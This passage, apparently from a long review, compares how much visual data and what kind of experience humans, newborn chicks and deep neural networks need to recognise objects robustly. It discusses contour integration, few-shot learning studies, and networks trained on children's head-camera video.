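Networks with a higher integration bias were also more robust to ordinary image corruptions (r = 0.671 across 50 networks). But integration bias correlated just as strongly with accuracy on undistorted ImageNet photographs (r = 0.67), so it may be a sign of a generally better network rather than a specific cause of robustness.

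Lonnqvist and colleagues obtained more direct evidence about shape by training small ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet photographs and fragmented versions of them. These networks developed a stronger shape bias than the network that Geirhos and colleagues had trained on restyled photographs, but they became slightly worse at recognising colour photographs. Adding complete outlines instead of fragments had little or no effect. Adding only phosphenes raised shape bias, so the networks could learn to favour shape without seeing directional fragments. The bias may come from having to combine scattered pieces of any kind.

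### Whether contour integration needs recurrence

Neuroscientists have traditionally explained contour integration with connections between neighbouring cells in the primary visual cortex. A cell that responds to a short line can strengthen the responses of cells tuned to continuations of that line. Lonnqvist and colleagues argue that such connections are unnecessary, because networks without them can learn to integrate contours.

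This argument is weaker for vision transformers, which compare every patch of an image with every other. *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (Adeli, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) likens these comparisons to the long-range connections in the visual cortex. AlexNet is a better test because it has no such comparisons and no feedback. *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration* (Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, 2025) tested whether AlexNet could detect a contour hidden among distractors.

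Their images contained 256 small striped patches. In half of the images, 12 of the patches lined up to form a path, while the rest pointed in random directions. The other half were identical except that those 12 patches also pointed in random directions. A network could therefore find the path only from the patches' alignment, not their positions.

On the contour task, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, a classifier using AlexNet's internal representations was at most 60% accurate with an untrained network and at most 68% accurate after the network had trained on ImageNet. When Doshi and colleagues continued training the whole network on the task, accuracy rose to 94.3%. They then shifted the patches sideways by up to 8 pixels, which broke the smooth path but left neighbouring patches close together and pointing in similar directions. Accuracy fell almost to chance, so the network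 must have relied on the path's continuity.

The deeper layers did best, which Doshi and colleagues attribute to each layer combining information from a larger area than the one before. Their result shows that feedforward processing can be enough for contour integration, but not that people do it this way. AlexNet's modest score after ordinary ImageNet training suggests that learning to recognise a million photographs provides only part of the ability. The fine-tuned network was most like people when its extra training favoured gently curving paths.

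Recurrence helps people in some tasks. In *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, people were about 79% correct when a mask appeared 17 milliseconds after an image, compared with about 88% when it appeared after 600 milliseconds. The early mask disrupts recurrent processing, but it also leaves less time for other processing.

But recurrence may not explain why people and networks make different errors. If feedback in the brain caused the difference, people should make more network-like errors when they have less time to look. *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* (2026) reports that shorter viewing times did not make people's errors more like those of the networks. At every duration, all ten networks agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. People agreed on which undistorted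 photographs were hard after seeing them for only 17 milliseconds.

### Approaching the human strategy

Huber and colleagues concluded that networks need more data than people and use a different strategy. The results on contour integration support the conclusion about data but cast doubt on the one about strategy. If networks come to join fragments by direction as their training sets grow, those trained on the most images may be starting to use the human strategy, although they need far more images than people do to learn it.

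People may partly learn this ability as well. Milne and colleagues cite earlier research in which children became much better between the ages of 4 and 12 at finding a contour among distractors. Younger children had particular trouble when the pieces of the contour were far apart. Learning from experience could explain the improvement, but so could brain maturation during these years.

*Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows more directly that visual experience can change how networks complete shapes. The experiment used a masked autoencoder, a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of images. The researchers continued training one copy on 100,000 photographs and another on altered versions of them that kept some texture and rough form but broke up the objects.

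They then tested both copies on figures whose corners suggest a shape even though the middle of each side is missing. They scored how closely the edges each network filled in matched the expected ones, with 1 as a perfect match. The copy trained on photographs scored 0.52 and the other scored 0.26. In another test, the hidden part of a cross could contain either a straight edge, which would continue the nearby lines, or an arm, which would make the cross symmetrical. The copy trained on photographs tended to fill in the arm, while the other filled in the straight edge.

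The two copies had the same design and earlier training, so the later images must have caused the difference. But Li and colleagues started from a network that could already complete shapes, so their experiment does not show how the ability first develops. A network may also complete shapes as people do without recognising objects as they do. Athreya and Malladi tested several image networks on silhouettes, and the two trained to fill in hidden patches, one of them a masked autoencoder, had the lowest error consistency with people.

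Networks can also become more human-like without more data. Adeli and colleagues placed two dots on photographs and asked 72 students whether both were on the same object. The students were right 90% of the time. The researchers then trained a classifier to answer the same question from each network's internal representations. For transformers trained with labels, accuracy was 70.6% with the standard ImageNet training set and 72.2% with a larger one. A masked autoencoder, which learns without labels, reached 80.7% without a large training set. DINOv3, which combined learning without labels with a large training set, reached 91.9% and was also the best at predicting how long people took to answer.

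*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* tested whether networks use the arrangement of an object's parts. It used pairs of images that arrange the same pieces into different objects, so an observer can tell them apart only by how the pieces fit together. Of the 86 networks tested, the best were transformers trained either without labels or with text, including DINOv2. Networks trained only with labels did worse, even when they were about as accurate on ordinary photographs.

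Aubret and Triesch used animal silhouettes whose upper half was flipped left to right, which puts the head at the wrong end but leaves ears and legs intact. This makes the animals harder for adults to recognise, but it hardly affected the networks. All the networks were less sensitive to the change than adults, and only some of those trained on very large web collections were clearly more sensitive than a network that can process only small patches. DINOv2 and similar networks can therefore use the arrangement of parts when an image contains no other clue, but they largely ignore it when an ear or a leg is enough to identify the animal.

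## Teaching people and networks the same new objects

Any estimate of how many images a child has seen depends on what counts as an image. Researchers can avoid this problem by using the same pictures to teach people and networks objects that are new to both. Huber, Mast and Wichmann (2024) did this in *Comparing Supervised Learning Dynamics* and found that networks learned about as much from 36 images as people did. Their study is the main evidence against the view that people are always more data-efficient than networks. They also found a difference in how people and networks learn, which they call a generalisation lag.

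### Three families of artificial objects

The researchers wanted natural-looking objects that nobody had seen before, so they used a program that imitates embryo growth and evolution. Starting from a solid with 20 triangular faces, the program grew three different parent objects, then 100 varied descendants of each. People and networks had to learn to distinguish the three families, called Lauz, Puns and Eulf. As with many natural categories, members of a family look alike, but no single feature defines the family. People struggled to tell the families apart in a pretest, so the researchers kept only the half of each family whose members were most similar.

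The 36 training images showed six objects from each family, each from two angles. In each of six rounds, learners went through all 36 images and then took a test on 51 new ones. For each family, every test included eight new views of one training object and nine views of an object that had not appeared before.

Twelve people took part at the University of Bern. They saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask, and chose one of the three families. During training, their choice lit up green or red, and after a mistake the screen showed the right answer. They got no feedback during tests because the networks did not learn during tests either.

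Three of the six networks were older convolutional designs (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) and three were newer (ConvNeXt, EfficientNet and a vision transformer, ViT). All had trained on ImageNet, which the researchers hoped would stand in for some of adults' visual knowledge. They gave each network a new output layer with three possible answers and trained it for six passes through the 36 images, without data augmentation. They repeated this 20 times for each network.

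### Accuracy and data efficiency

| Observer | Training images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| People | 78.96% | 75.35% |
| Older networks | 92.27% | 74.64% |
| Newer networks | 96.34% | 83.13% |

On new images, people were about as accurate as the older networks and less accurate than the newer ones. By the second round, both people and networks scored clearly above the 33% expected from guessing. Neither did consistently better on new views of familiar objects than on unfamiliar objects.

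The human figures come from the sixth round, while each network's come from its best round. This favours the networks. Some of them got worse at recognising new images towards the end of training, a sign that they had fitted the 36 training images too closely.

Huber and colleagues define data efficiency as the gain in test accuracy per training image in each round:

data efficiency = (test accuracy after this round − test accuracy after the previous round) / number of training images

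For the first round, the researchers used 33.33% as the previous accuracy, so a learner who reaches 51.33% has gained 18 percentage points from 36 images, or 0.5 points per image. Over all six rounds, people gained 42 points from 216 presentations, an average of about 0.19 points per presentation. The researchers found similar data efficiency for people, older networks and newer networks.

This measure adds little to the accuracy scores. All the learners trained on the same 36 images, so the measure only expresses the slope of the learning curve in different units. It also can't show how many images each learner would need to reach a given accuracy, because that would require training sets of different sizes.

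### The generalisation lag

The networks' accuracy on training images rose well ahead of their accuracy on new images, while the two stayed close together for people. The generalisation lag is the average size of this gap:

lag = (1 / number of rounds counted) × sum of (training accuracy − test accuracy)

The average leaves out rounds before training accuracy is clearly above chance and rounds after test accuracy starts to fall. Suppose a network scores 60%, 80% and 90% on the training images in three rounds, and 50%, 60% and 75% on the tests. The gaps are 10, 20 and 15 percentage points, which average 15, so the lag is 0.15.

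| Observer | Generalisation lag |
|---|---|
| People | 0.002 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.048 |
| VGG-16 | 0.107 |
| AlexNet | 0.122 |
| ViT | 0.178 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.232 |
| EfficientNet | 0.256 |

The paper's text gives 0.251 for EfficientNet instead of 0.256. Neither a network's size nor its accuracy on ImageNet predicted its lag.

Huber and colleagues interpret the lag as a sign that networks learn in two stages, first learning features specific to the training images and later refining them into features that also work for new images. They think people learn the general features from the start. An earlier version of the paper, *Immediate generalisation in humans but a generalisation lag in deep neural networks*, had the subtitle "evidence for representational divergence?"

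However, the networks may have been memorising individual images and learning the family resemblances at the same time rather than in two stages, since they were above chance on new images by the second round. A lag also doesn't mean that a learner generalises badly, since the newer networks had one but recognised more of the new images than people did.

People's lower training accuracy could explain part of the difference. The older networks matched people on new images, so their larger final gap between training and test accuracy comes almost entirely from the training images, where they scored 92% and people scored 79%. People saw 36 similar-looking pictures for less than a third of a second at a time, and may have been unable to memorise them. Occasional guesses would matter much less, since guessing on one trial in five would make a person's gap only a fifth smaller. Comparing test scores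 when people and networks had the same training accuracy would help to separate the effects of weaker memory and better generalisation.

The timing of the measurements also makes the human lag look smaller. Training accuracy is an average over a round in which the learner is still improving, while the test comes at the end of the round. In the sixth round, people were 3.6 percentage points more accurate on training images than on new ones. Their average lag was only 0.002, so they must have done slightly better on the new images in the earlier rounds. The same timing reduces the networks' lag, so it can't explain why their lag is larger than people's.

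Batch normalisation may have increased the lag of ResNet-50 and EfficientNet, which had the largest lags and are the only two of the six networks that use it. This method rescales signals inside the network, normally using averages from the current batch of images during training and stored averages during testing. The researchers trained with batches of only four images, so the two sets of averages could differ considerably. But the other four networks also had a larger lag than people.

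### How far the match extends

Huber and colleagues analysed only seven of the 12 participants, excluding one who was above chance from the start and four who showed no clear improvement during training. Leaving out people who did not learn probably raised the human average, while the network averages include all 20 runs, some of which went much worse than others. The exclusions therefore don't explain why networks did as well as people. But the seven people gave only 357 answers in the last test, so the human score has a margin of error of at least 4 or 5 percentage points.

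The study also used only one set of objects and the same training settings for every network. Other settings might have changed the networks' accuracy or their lag. The researchers recommend repeating the experiment with different objects and settings, and with networks whose earlier training images are closer to what people see.

The most important limitation is that the networks had already trained on at least 1.3 million photographs, about 36,000 times as many images as the experiment gave them. Adults had decades of visual experience too, but nobody knows whether the two kinds of preparation are equally useful. The experiment therefore measures how efficiently a trained visual system learns new categories, and gives little evidence of how much data it takes to build one. Networks could need far more images than children to become robust and still need no more than adults to learn what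 a Lauz looks like. The test images were also undistorted, so the study did not measure how much data robustness requires.

### Learning from one or a few examples

By the first test, learners had already seen 12 images of each family. *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?* (Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) measured learning from the first image and found that people had an early advantage.

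The researchers created 128 artificial objects and grouped them into 64 pairs. For each pair, people completed 100 trials. In each trial, they saw one of the two objects for about 200 milliseconds, pressed one of two keys, and learned whether they were right. No image appeared twice, and the object's position, size, orientation and background kept changing. The experiments produced 371,000 human trials.

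People had to guess on the first trial, but were right 65% of the time on the second, after a single example. They reached 75% after about four examples and 87% by the last trial.

Lee and DiCarlo compared them with 2,408 learning models. Each model took fixed internal features from a network trained on ImageNet and learned only how to use them to choose between the two keys. Every model was less accurate than people were on average over the first five trials, but many matched or exceeded average human accuracy over the last six. People differed widely, though. Of the 22 who completed all 64 pairs, five were reliably better than the best model over the whole experiment, averaging 92% accuracy to its 88%.

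These results are compatible with those of Huber and colleagues. If people are ahead mainly during the first few examples, their lead could disappear before a test after 36 images. The studies also differ because Lee and DiCarlo asked learners to recognise individual objects instead of families and kept their models' visual features fixed, while Huber and colleagues continued to train the networks.

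A second experiment by Lee and DiCarlo tested robustness directly. People learned each pair of objects from one image per object, then saw altered versions of those images. They recognised the objects almost perfectly when the object was moved or rotated within the picture, or when the background or contrast changed. When the images were blurred, noisy, missing pixels or changed in size, people recognised the objects more accurately than the 1% of models that had best matched human learning in the first experiment.

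The early advantage may come from what people already know. Lee and DiCarlo tried seven learning rules and found that the visual features the models started with explained nearly all the variation in how closely they matched human learning, while the choice of rule explained less than 0.1%. This suggests that better features would make a model learn more like people, but all seven rules were simple and closely related, so a very different way of learning might also help. The review *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* describes experiments in which people drew varied new members of a category after seeing one example. Some theories explain this kind of ability by proposing that people build an internal model of an object, which none of Lee and DiCarlo's models did.

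The brain's visual features don't necessarily stay fixed either. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* examined how object training changes a late stage of the monkey visual system. According to the McGovern Institute's *how visual learning happens in the brain* (2026), models from that research indicated that this area holds more information about objects' locations after an animal learns new objects. Lee and DiCarlo expected such changes to be modest and to take longer than their own experiments, which lasted minutes.

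### Prior learning and the shape of the learning curve

Other comparisons of learning curves also suggest that earlier experience matters. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2023), 91 people sorted 120 everyday photographs into two groups. The correct group depended on a property, such as how metallic or food-related the picture was, that people had to discover from feedback. Another 82 people learned which of two photographs would earn a larger reward.

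No photograph appeared twice, but people and the best of 86 networks found the relevant property within a few trials. As in Lee and DiCarlo's study, only a simple final stage of each network learned during the task. Networks that had previously trained on more images predicted people's choices better (a correlation of 0.52). Among networks trained on the same 15 million images, those that had learned to match images with text predicted people's choices better than those that had learned from images alone.

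Whether people or networks learn a category better can also depend on what defines it. Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, taught made-up categories to 24 children aged 5 to 7 and to a ResNet-18. Each learner saw six pairs of objects, with labels on one, three or all six pairs. When only one pair was labelled and the pairs were easy to compare, children scored 100% on categories defined by shape and the network scored 53%. On categories defined by size, children scored 69% and the network 91%.

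The conditions were less equal than they appear. The network went through its images 200 times, and its training data indicated whether the two objects in each unlabelled pair belonged to the same category. Children were only asked to look at the pairs. The children's score counted how many of the six category members they picked out, so a child who picked every object would have scored 100%. The network's score also counted mistakes on objects outside the category. Even so, the reversal between shape and size makes it hard to say that either learner is more efficient in general.

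Similar learning curves can also result from how researchers set up a model. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught 207 people to classify drawings of bugs by three simple features. They then trained a separate small network on each person's sequence of 240 trials. The networks improved much as people did, but the researchers had chosen the networks' learning rate, internal noise and rate of random answers to fit the human results. The similar speed is therefore not independent evidence that people and networks are equally efficient. The study also found that practice on a simpler task changed how much people benefited from seeing easy examples first, so earlier learning can affect how people learn as well as what they know.

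*Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks* (Jang and Tong, 2025) applied this approach to distorted images, though with familiar objects such as owls and teapots. Twenty people practised on 800 noisy photographs, and six networks pretrained on ImageNet were trained on the same ones. Both became better at recognising new photographs in noise. The networks initially tolerated much less noise than people, but after training they tolerated about as much as people who had practised.

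However, the networks needed many more presentations. They went through the 800 photographs 100 times, with varying amounts of noise, while people saw each photograph once. That one viewing was unusually informative because the picture emerged gradually from the noise until the person recognised it.

In a second experiment, 32 people practised on either animals or man-made objects. They improved only on the kind they had practised, while the networks improved on both. Jang and Tong suspected that people had already learned to cope with noise in general from rain, snow and dust. They therefore first trained the networks with weaker noise, until the networks were about as robust as people before practice. Further training then helped the networks, like people, only with the kind of object they trained on.

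This is good evidence that a difference in earlier experience can look like a difference in how people and networks learn. Experience was only roughly matched, because the networks' first round of noise training used the same 800 photographs, which people had not seen before they practised. The noise training also helped with several other kinds of noise, but barely with blur. So networks can gain some general robustness from a few hundred noisy photographs, at least when they have already learned from more than a million clear ones.

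## Networks trained on what a child or a newborn chick has seen

Most comparisons of how much data people and networks need vary both the learner and the material it learns from. Networks usually train on photographs from the web, while a child sees a continuous view of a few rooms and the people and things in them. To separate these effects, researchers have trained networks on video from cameras worn by young children and on simulated views from the chambers where newborn chicks grew up.

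These experiments bear on two of the explanations that Huber and colleagues offered for why children need so little data. If the reason is that children get better data, a network should also learn well from a small amount of it. If networks still fall short, the difference is more likely to lie in the learner, for example in inductive biases that the brain has evolved.

### Video from single children

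In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2024) trained networks on SAYCam, a collection of head-camera video from three children. Recording began at 6 to 8 months of age and ended at 24 to 31 months, usually with one or two hours of video a week. They trained a separate network on each child's video and another on all three children's, using five frames from each second of video.

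The networks learned without labels. The method that worked best, DINO, gives two copies of a network differently cropped, recoloured or blurred versions of the same frame and trains one copy to match the other's internal description. Orhan and Lake then froze the network and, for most of the tests, used labels to train a simple classifier on its descriptions.

They tested the networks on nine tasks. Five involved naming objects: in ImageNet photographs, in ecoset photographs, in the 17 altered datasets of the 2021 benchmark, on plain white backgrounds, and against backgrounds that the classifier had not seen. The other four were labelling frames from one child's own video, recognising types of place, and marking out objects in photographs and in video clips. The table gives average scores as a percentage of the score of a network with the same design trained on all of ImageNet.

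| Training data | Average relative score |
|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.3 million photographs | 100% |
| Short YouTube clips, 200 hours | 74.5% |
| All three children, 472 hours | 70.2% |
| Child S, 194 hours | 69.7% |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 69.7% |
| Child A, 141 hours | 66.5% |
| Adult head-camera video, 200 hours | 65.6% |
| Child Y, 137 hours | 64.5% |
| None (untrained network) | 18.6% |

At 12 waking hours a day, 194 hours is about 16 days of one child's life, so a network can learn a lot from very little of a child's experience. But for the ImageNet test, the classifier trained on labels for all 1.3 million photographs, which is help that no child gets. The untrained network's low score shows that these labels were not enough by themselves.

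The results give no sign that a child's view is especially good training data for such a network. Child S's video had about 3.5 million frames, but the network trained on them did only as well as one trained on about 130,000 photographs. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so each adds little. Adult video worked about as well as the children's, and varied YouTube clips worked slightly better. However, scores differed so much between tasks that the small gaps in the table are unreliable.

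The networks were particularly poor at separating objects from backgrounds. Those trained on child video responded more to an object's surroundings than the ImageNet network did, which lowered their accuracy when the background changed. Networks trained on small parts of ImageNet had a similar weakness, so the cause may be too little variety in the backgrounds rather than anything peculiar to children's video. Orhan and Lake also trained networks to complete a picture from its upper half. The network trained on child S usually got the colour, texture and rough outline right, but it could not draw plausible legs for a dog.

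The networks had no touch or sound input and no control over where they looked, so a better test of Huber and colleagues' first explanation would include all three.

### How much video would be enough

Even the three children's combined video covers only about 40 days of waking life. Orhan (2021) had earlier tried to estimate how much video a network would need to reach human accuracy, in *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*. The training set held 1,301 hours of video, including about 500 hours from children's head cameras, and about half of the total was films.

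Orhan trained networks on 0.1%, 1%, 10% and all of the video, then measured how often the right ImageNet label was among their top five guesses. A straight line fitted the results reasonably well when accuracy was plotted against the logarithm of the hours:

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(hours)

Here *b* is the number of percentage points gained each time the amount of video grows tenfold. Orhan extended the line to 90%, a rough lower limit for human accuracy on this test. The table shows an estimate of how many years of video two learning methods would need to reach that accuracy. The methods are DINO and temporal classification, which trains a network to tell which five-minute stretch of video a frame came from.

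| Labelled photographs used after the video | Temporal classification | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of ImageNet | 900,000 years | 1.4 billion years |
| 2% of ImageNet | 6,400 years | 2.3 million years |
| All of ImageNet, training only a final layer | 3.9 years | 1,000 years |

The first row matches an experiment in which people studied 13 examples of each class. The second partly allows for people already knowing many of the classes. Orhan does not consider the third comparable with the human experiment, because people did not get that many labelled examples.

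These estimates vary so widely because a small difference in slope adds up over a long extrapolation. With all the video and 1% of the labels, the two methods were almost equally accurate, at 42.6% and 43.7%, and both needed about 47 more points. Orhan's estimates imply a gain of about 7 points per tenfold increase in data for temporal classification and about 4.6 points for DINO. At those rates, temporal classification needs nearly seven tenfold increases and DINO needs ten, which makes the estimate for DINO more than a thousand times larger.

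DINO's slope was lower mainly because it did better when video was scarce, leading by almost 9 points with only 1.3 hours. It therefore received the far worse estimate even though it learned more from an hour of video, which is a good reason not to read these numbers as measures of data efficiency.

For the 17 altered datasets, the estimate was about 33 million years with temporal classification and more than a trillion with DINO. Orhan described the DINO figure as too large to be meaningful. The measurements covered a thousandfold range of data, and the straight lines extended that range by a factor of millions or billions. Orhan expected the straight-line trend to stop holding near human accuracy.

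### From a million years to two

Two years later, the same researcher reached a very different answer in *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity* (Orhan, 2023), arguing that the earlier networks had been too small and their images too coarse. By a conservative estimate, the visual parts of the human brain have about 100 trillion connections, while the largest network in the new study had 633 million weights.

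The new training set had 4,971 hours of video, three quarters of it from adults' head cameras and a tenth from children's. Orhan trained 78 networks to fill in hidden parts of images, and varied their size and image resolution as well as the amount of video. The fitted formula multiplies three terms:

accuracy = (a₁ log *n* + b₁) × (a₂ log *d* + b₂) × (a₃ log *r* + b₃)

Here *n* is the amount of video, *d* is the number of weights and *r* is the number of pixels per image. If *d* and *r* stay fixed, the last two terms are constants and the formula becomes a straight line like the one from 2021. It still gives an estimate of 1 million to 100 million years for the smallest network. If all three quantities grow together, each term increases the effect of the others.

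Quadrupling the amount of video, the network size and the image size from the largest run raised the predicted ImageNet accuracy from 71.4% to 93.6%. That would take 2.3 years of video, a network with 2.5 billion weights and images of 952 by 952 pixels. The estimate of how much video is needed shrank mostly because the calculation assumed a larger network and sharper images, which increase the gain from each hour of video.

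Distorted images require a longer extrapolation. The best network trained so far scored 39.0% on the 17 datasets, compared with 72.3% for people. A network with 25 times the video (14.2 years), weights and pixels is predicted to score 70.6%. Both network scores depend on labels for 2% of ImageNet. With only the practice images that human participants received instead of those labels, the prediction falls to 45.0%.

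The new estimates deserve caution for two reasons. The formula has no upper limit, and its curve bends upward when all three quantities grow together. Doubling them once more would take the predicted ImageNet accuracy above 100%, so the formula must fail somewhere close to the level that matters. The estimates are also in years of video running day and night. At 12 waking hours a day, 2.3 years becomes 4.6, about the age of a preschooler, but 14.2 years becomes 28. Children of 4 to 6 already cope well with moderate noise, so even on this optimistic projection, networks would need several times a young child's visual experience to become robust to distortion.

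### More hours and a better camera

In *The BabyView dataset*, Long, Sparks and colleagues (2024) tested whether better recordings would help. They describe 868 hours of video from 31 families, with children aged 5 months to 3 years. Their camera was sharper and steadier than SAYCam's, and its tall field of view took in both adults' faces and the objects in a child's hands. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026), a benchmark for networks that learn from infants' video and language, describes BabyView as the largest naturalistic collection of its kind.

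BabyView's better camera made almost no difference to object recognition. The researchers trained DINOv2, a later version of DINO, on the videos, then trained a simple classifier with ImageNet's labels. Accuracy on ImageNet was 52.5% after training on SAYCam and 52.2% after training on a similar amount of BabyView. Training on both gave 53.3%, and doubling the BabyView share did not change that. The same method reached 77.6% when trained on ImageNet photographs.

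Long and colleagues estimated from these and smaller training sets that matching people would take more than 10 million hours (over 1,100 years) of video. But they used only one size of network, so they did not test Orhan's prediction that larger networks given sharper images would need far less video.

The learning method made a much larger difference than the extra video did. MoCo v3, trained on the same 430 hours of BabyView, scored 27.3%, about half of DINOv2's score. Any estimate of how much video is needed therefore applies to one learning method, and a better method could lower it.

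ImageNet may also be the wrong target. As Long and colleagues point out, toddlers can't name all its 1,000 classes either. Toddlers see a few objects often and many others rarely. Current networks learn poorly from this mixture, but it may suit children. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) proposes that repeated views of individual objects allow infants to generalise from few examples. Its images show eight kinds of object and come from mealtimes in a collection of head-camera video from 100 infants.

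### A learning method that suits child video

In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) changed what a network has to predict. Their network receives one complete video frame and a tenth of another, taken a fraction of a second earlier or later in the same scene, and has to fill in the rest of the partial frame. The complete frame shows what things look like, so the network can use the few visible patches of the partial frame to work out how those things moved.

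Once the network is trained, the researchers can use it to find an object without labels or further training. They shift one small patch of a cup in the input and see which other parts of the picture the network moves with it. Those parts probably belong to the cup.

The network learned from 868 hours of BabyView video, roughly three months of waking life. It judged which of two points was farther away with over 90% accuracy, and it separated objects from their surroundings about as well as some programs trained on large sets of labelled outlines. A version trained on 132 hours from one child performed similarly on most tasks, even when it saw the clips only once and in order of the child's age.

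This success depended on how the network learned. Its performance fell substantially when the researchers hid equal shares of both frames. V-JEPA2, another network that learns from video, did almost perfectly on a test of simple physical events after its usual training, but not after training on BabyView. The child's video evidently contained enough information for these tasks, but V-JEPA2 could not extract it.

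The study is therefore evidence for Huber and colleagues' second explanation, that useful inductive biases reduce the need for data. Aw and colleagues built in the network's design, its learning rule and the procedures for getting answers from it, but no knowledge of particular objects. They suggest that evolution could supply similar procedures as fixed circuits in the brain. They had no results from children on matching tests, so they used other programs' scores as a stand-in. The network also does not name anything, so its success with distance and motion does not show that 868 hours would be enough to recognise a cup in a noisy picture.

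### One object in a white chamber

A head camera records a small sample of a child's life, but researchers can control everything that a newborn chick sees. In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) used this control to give chicks and networks the same visual environment.

The behavioural results came from an earlier experiment with 35 chicks, which hatched in darkness and were moved straight into separate chambers. A screen at one end or the other showed a single virtual object turning back and forth through 60 degrees. Newborn chicks imprint on such an object, becoming attached to it and trying to stay near it. After a week, the tests began, with the chick's own object on one screen and an unfamiliar one on the other. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time near its own object.

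The chicks recognised their object from the familiar angles and from 11 new ranges of angles. They succeeded even when the unfamiliar object looked more like the original view, pixel by pixel, than their own object did from its new angle.

Pandey and colleagues then rebuilt the chambers in a video game engine and sent a virtual animal around them, recording 10,000 images in each. They trained networks on these images without labels, using five learning methods, and added a simple classifier to tell the two objects apart. The networks were right on 68.5% to 82.6% of images from angles the classifier had not seen, compared with 50% for guessing.

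Counting one image per second of experience, the networks did not need more images than the chicks. Chicks in such experiments get more than 100 hours of experience with their object in the first week, or over 360,000 images. The best network stopped improving at about 20,000 different images, but it may have used each one many times, and its training also added blurred and recoloured versions.

This match is less impressive because in the main test the classifier learned from labelled images of both objects across 11 of the 12 ranges of angles, while the chicks had seen one object from one range. When the researchers gave the classifier only one range, its accuracy fell but stayed well above chance. Even then, it had labelled views of the second object, which the chicks never had.

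### What an untrained network can do

Pandey and colleagues also tested untrained networks to separate the effects of built-in structure from those of learning. With the same kind of classifier, an untrained network with 10 layers was right 60.1% of the time, and one with 34 layers was right 76.1% of the time. The larger untrained network beat the weakest trained network in the first experiment. A convolutional network has a helpful bias even before training, because it detects the same local patterns everywhere in an image and combines them step by step.

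The networks that benefited least from this built-in structure gained the most from learning. The 10-layer network improved by 28.8 points to 88.9% with its best learning method, while the 34-layer network gained only 4.2 points. In this task, structure and experience could partly replace each other, so it is hard to infer from a good score how much of an animal's ability is inborn.

Most of these networks learned from separate images, but chicks see objects move. In earlier experiments, chicks failed to develop normal object recognition when the object moved too fast or jerkily. Pandey and colleagues therefore also trained networks that used the timing of images to learn, and these succeeded and failed at some of the same angles as the chicks. This is stronger evidence of a shared strategy than a similar average score would be, although the comparison used two objects in a very simple environment.

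### Chicks that saw only line drawings

The experience also has to be the right kind. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* (Wood and Wood, 2024) compared chicks raised with a solid-looking object and chicks raised with a moving line drawing of it. The drawing kept the edges but removed colour, texture and shading. Each group then took the test with the kind of image it had grown up with.

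All 11 chicks in the first group recognised their object. Of the 12 raised with drawings, only four scored above chance, and those four did much worse than the first group. Two further experiments, one with an object that rotated through 360 degrees and one with flat shapes, gave the same overall result. So chicks don't seem to hatch with the ability to recognise objects from outlines. Adult humans and pigeons can do it, but they have already had ordinary visual experience.

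The failure was only partial, because in the first experiment the chicks raised with a drawing of one of the two objects scored above chance as a group. The test measures attachment as well as recognition. Chicks raised with drawings did worse even at the angles they had lived with for a week, so some may never have imprinted on the drawing. The chicks raised with solid-looking objects came from earlier published experiments, which makes the comparison less strict than if both groups had been raised at the same time.

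These results weaken the idea that people outdo networks on outlines because evolution supplied the ability fully formed. If it had, and if chicks are a fair guide, the chicks should have recognized objects in outline without having seen surfaces. Experience with real objects seems to prepare a brain for drawings, but the question remains why it prepares a child better than training on photographs prepares a network.

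### Categories in the brain at two months

Researchers cannot raise a child in a white chamber, so the evidence on people comes from testing infants as early as possible. In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) scanned the brains of awake infants looking at pictures from 12 familiar categories. They got usable scans from 101 two-month-olds and 44 nine-month-olds, and also scanned 17 adults.

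The researchers measured how similar the patterns of brain activity were for each pair of pictures. In a region that adults use to recognise objects, two pictures from the same category already produced more similar patterns at two months than two pictures from different categories. This held after they controlled for size, elongation, colour and compactness.

The brain patterns also reflected the division between animate and inanimate things, with a correlation that rose from 0.20 at two months to 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults. Another object-related region, on the side of the brain, matured later. At two months, its patterns hardly resembled those of adults, although some areas that normally come later in the chain of processing were more mature, so the visual system does not develop simply from its first stage to its last.

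O'Doherty and colleagues found similar patterns in a deep neural network. They conclude that infants' brains respond to features that can be learned from images. Such features therefore need not be inborn, but the finding doesn't show that infants learned them. A network could acquire through training the same features that a brain acquires partly through evolution.

The infants' age doesn't settle the matter either, because two months is long enough for a lot of learning. At 11.5 waking hours a day, the figure Huber and colleagues use for the first year, a two-month-old has been awake for about 700 hours. The true figure may be lower, since newborns sleep a lot, but it is not far from the length of the whole BabyView collection. The scans also don't show that an infant can use these categories to recognise anything, and they provide no evidence about robustness because the pictures were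 undistorted.

Tests closer to birth give a better idea of what evolution supplies. *Development of visual object recognition* (Ayzenberg and Behrmann) reviews evidence that the visual system's main areas and pathways are largely in place within days of birth. In newborn monkeys, cells in the primary visual cortex already respond to edges at particular angles. Newborn babies can tell simple shapes apart and recognise a shape when it is tilted in depth.

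Two-month-olds treat the two visible ends of a rod as one object when its middle is hidden, but newborns do not. Feedback connections are still sparse at four months, so this early grouping probably depends mostly on signals passing forward through the visual system. Researchers don't know whether it appears because infants have watched objects for two months or because their brains have matured, since the two happen together.

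## Training images that sharpen as infant sight does

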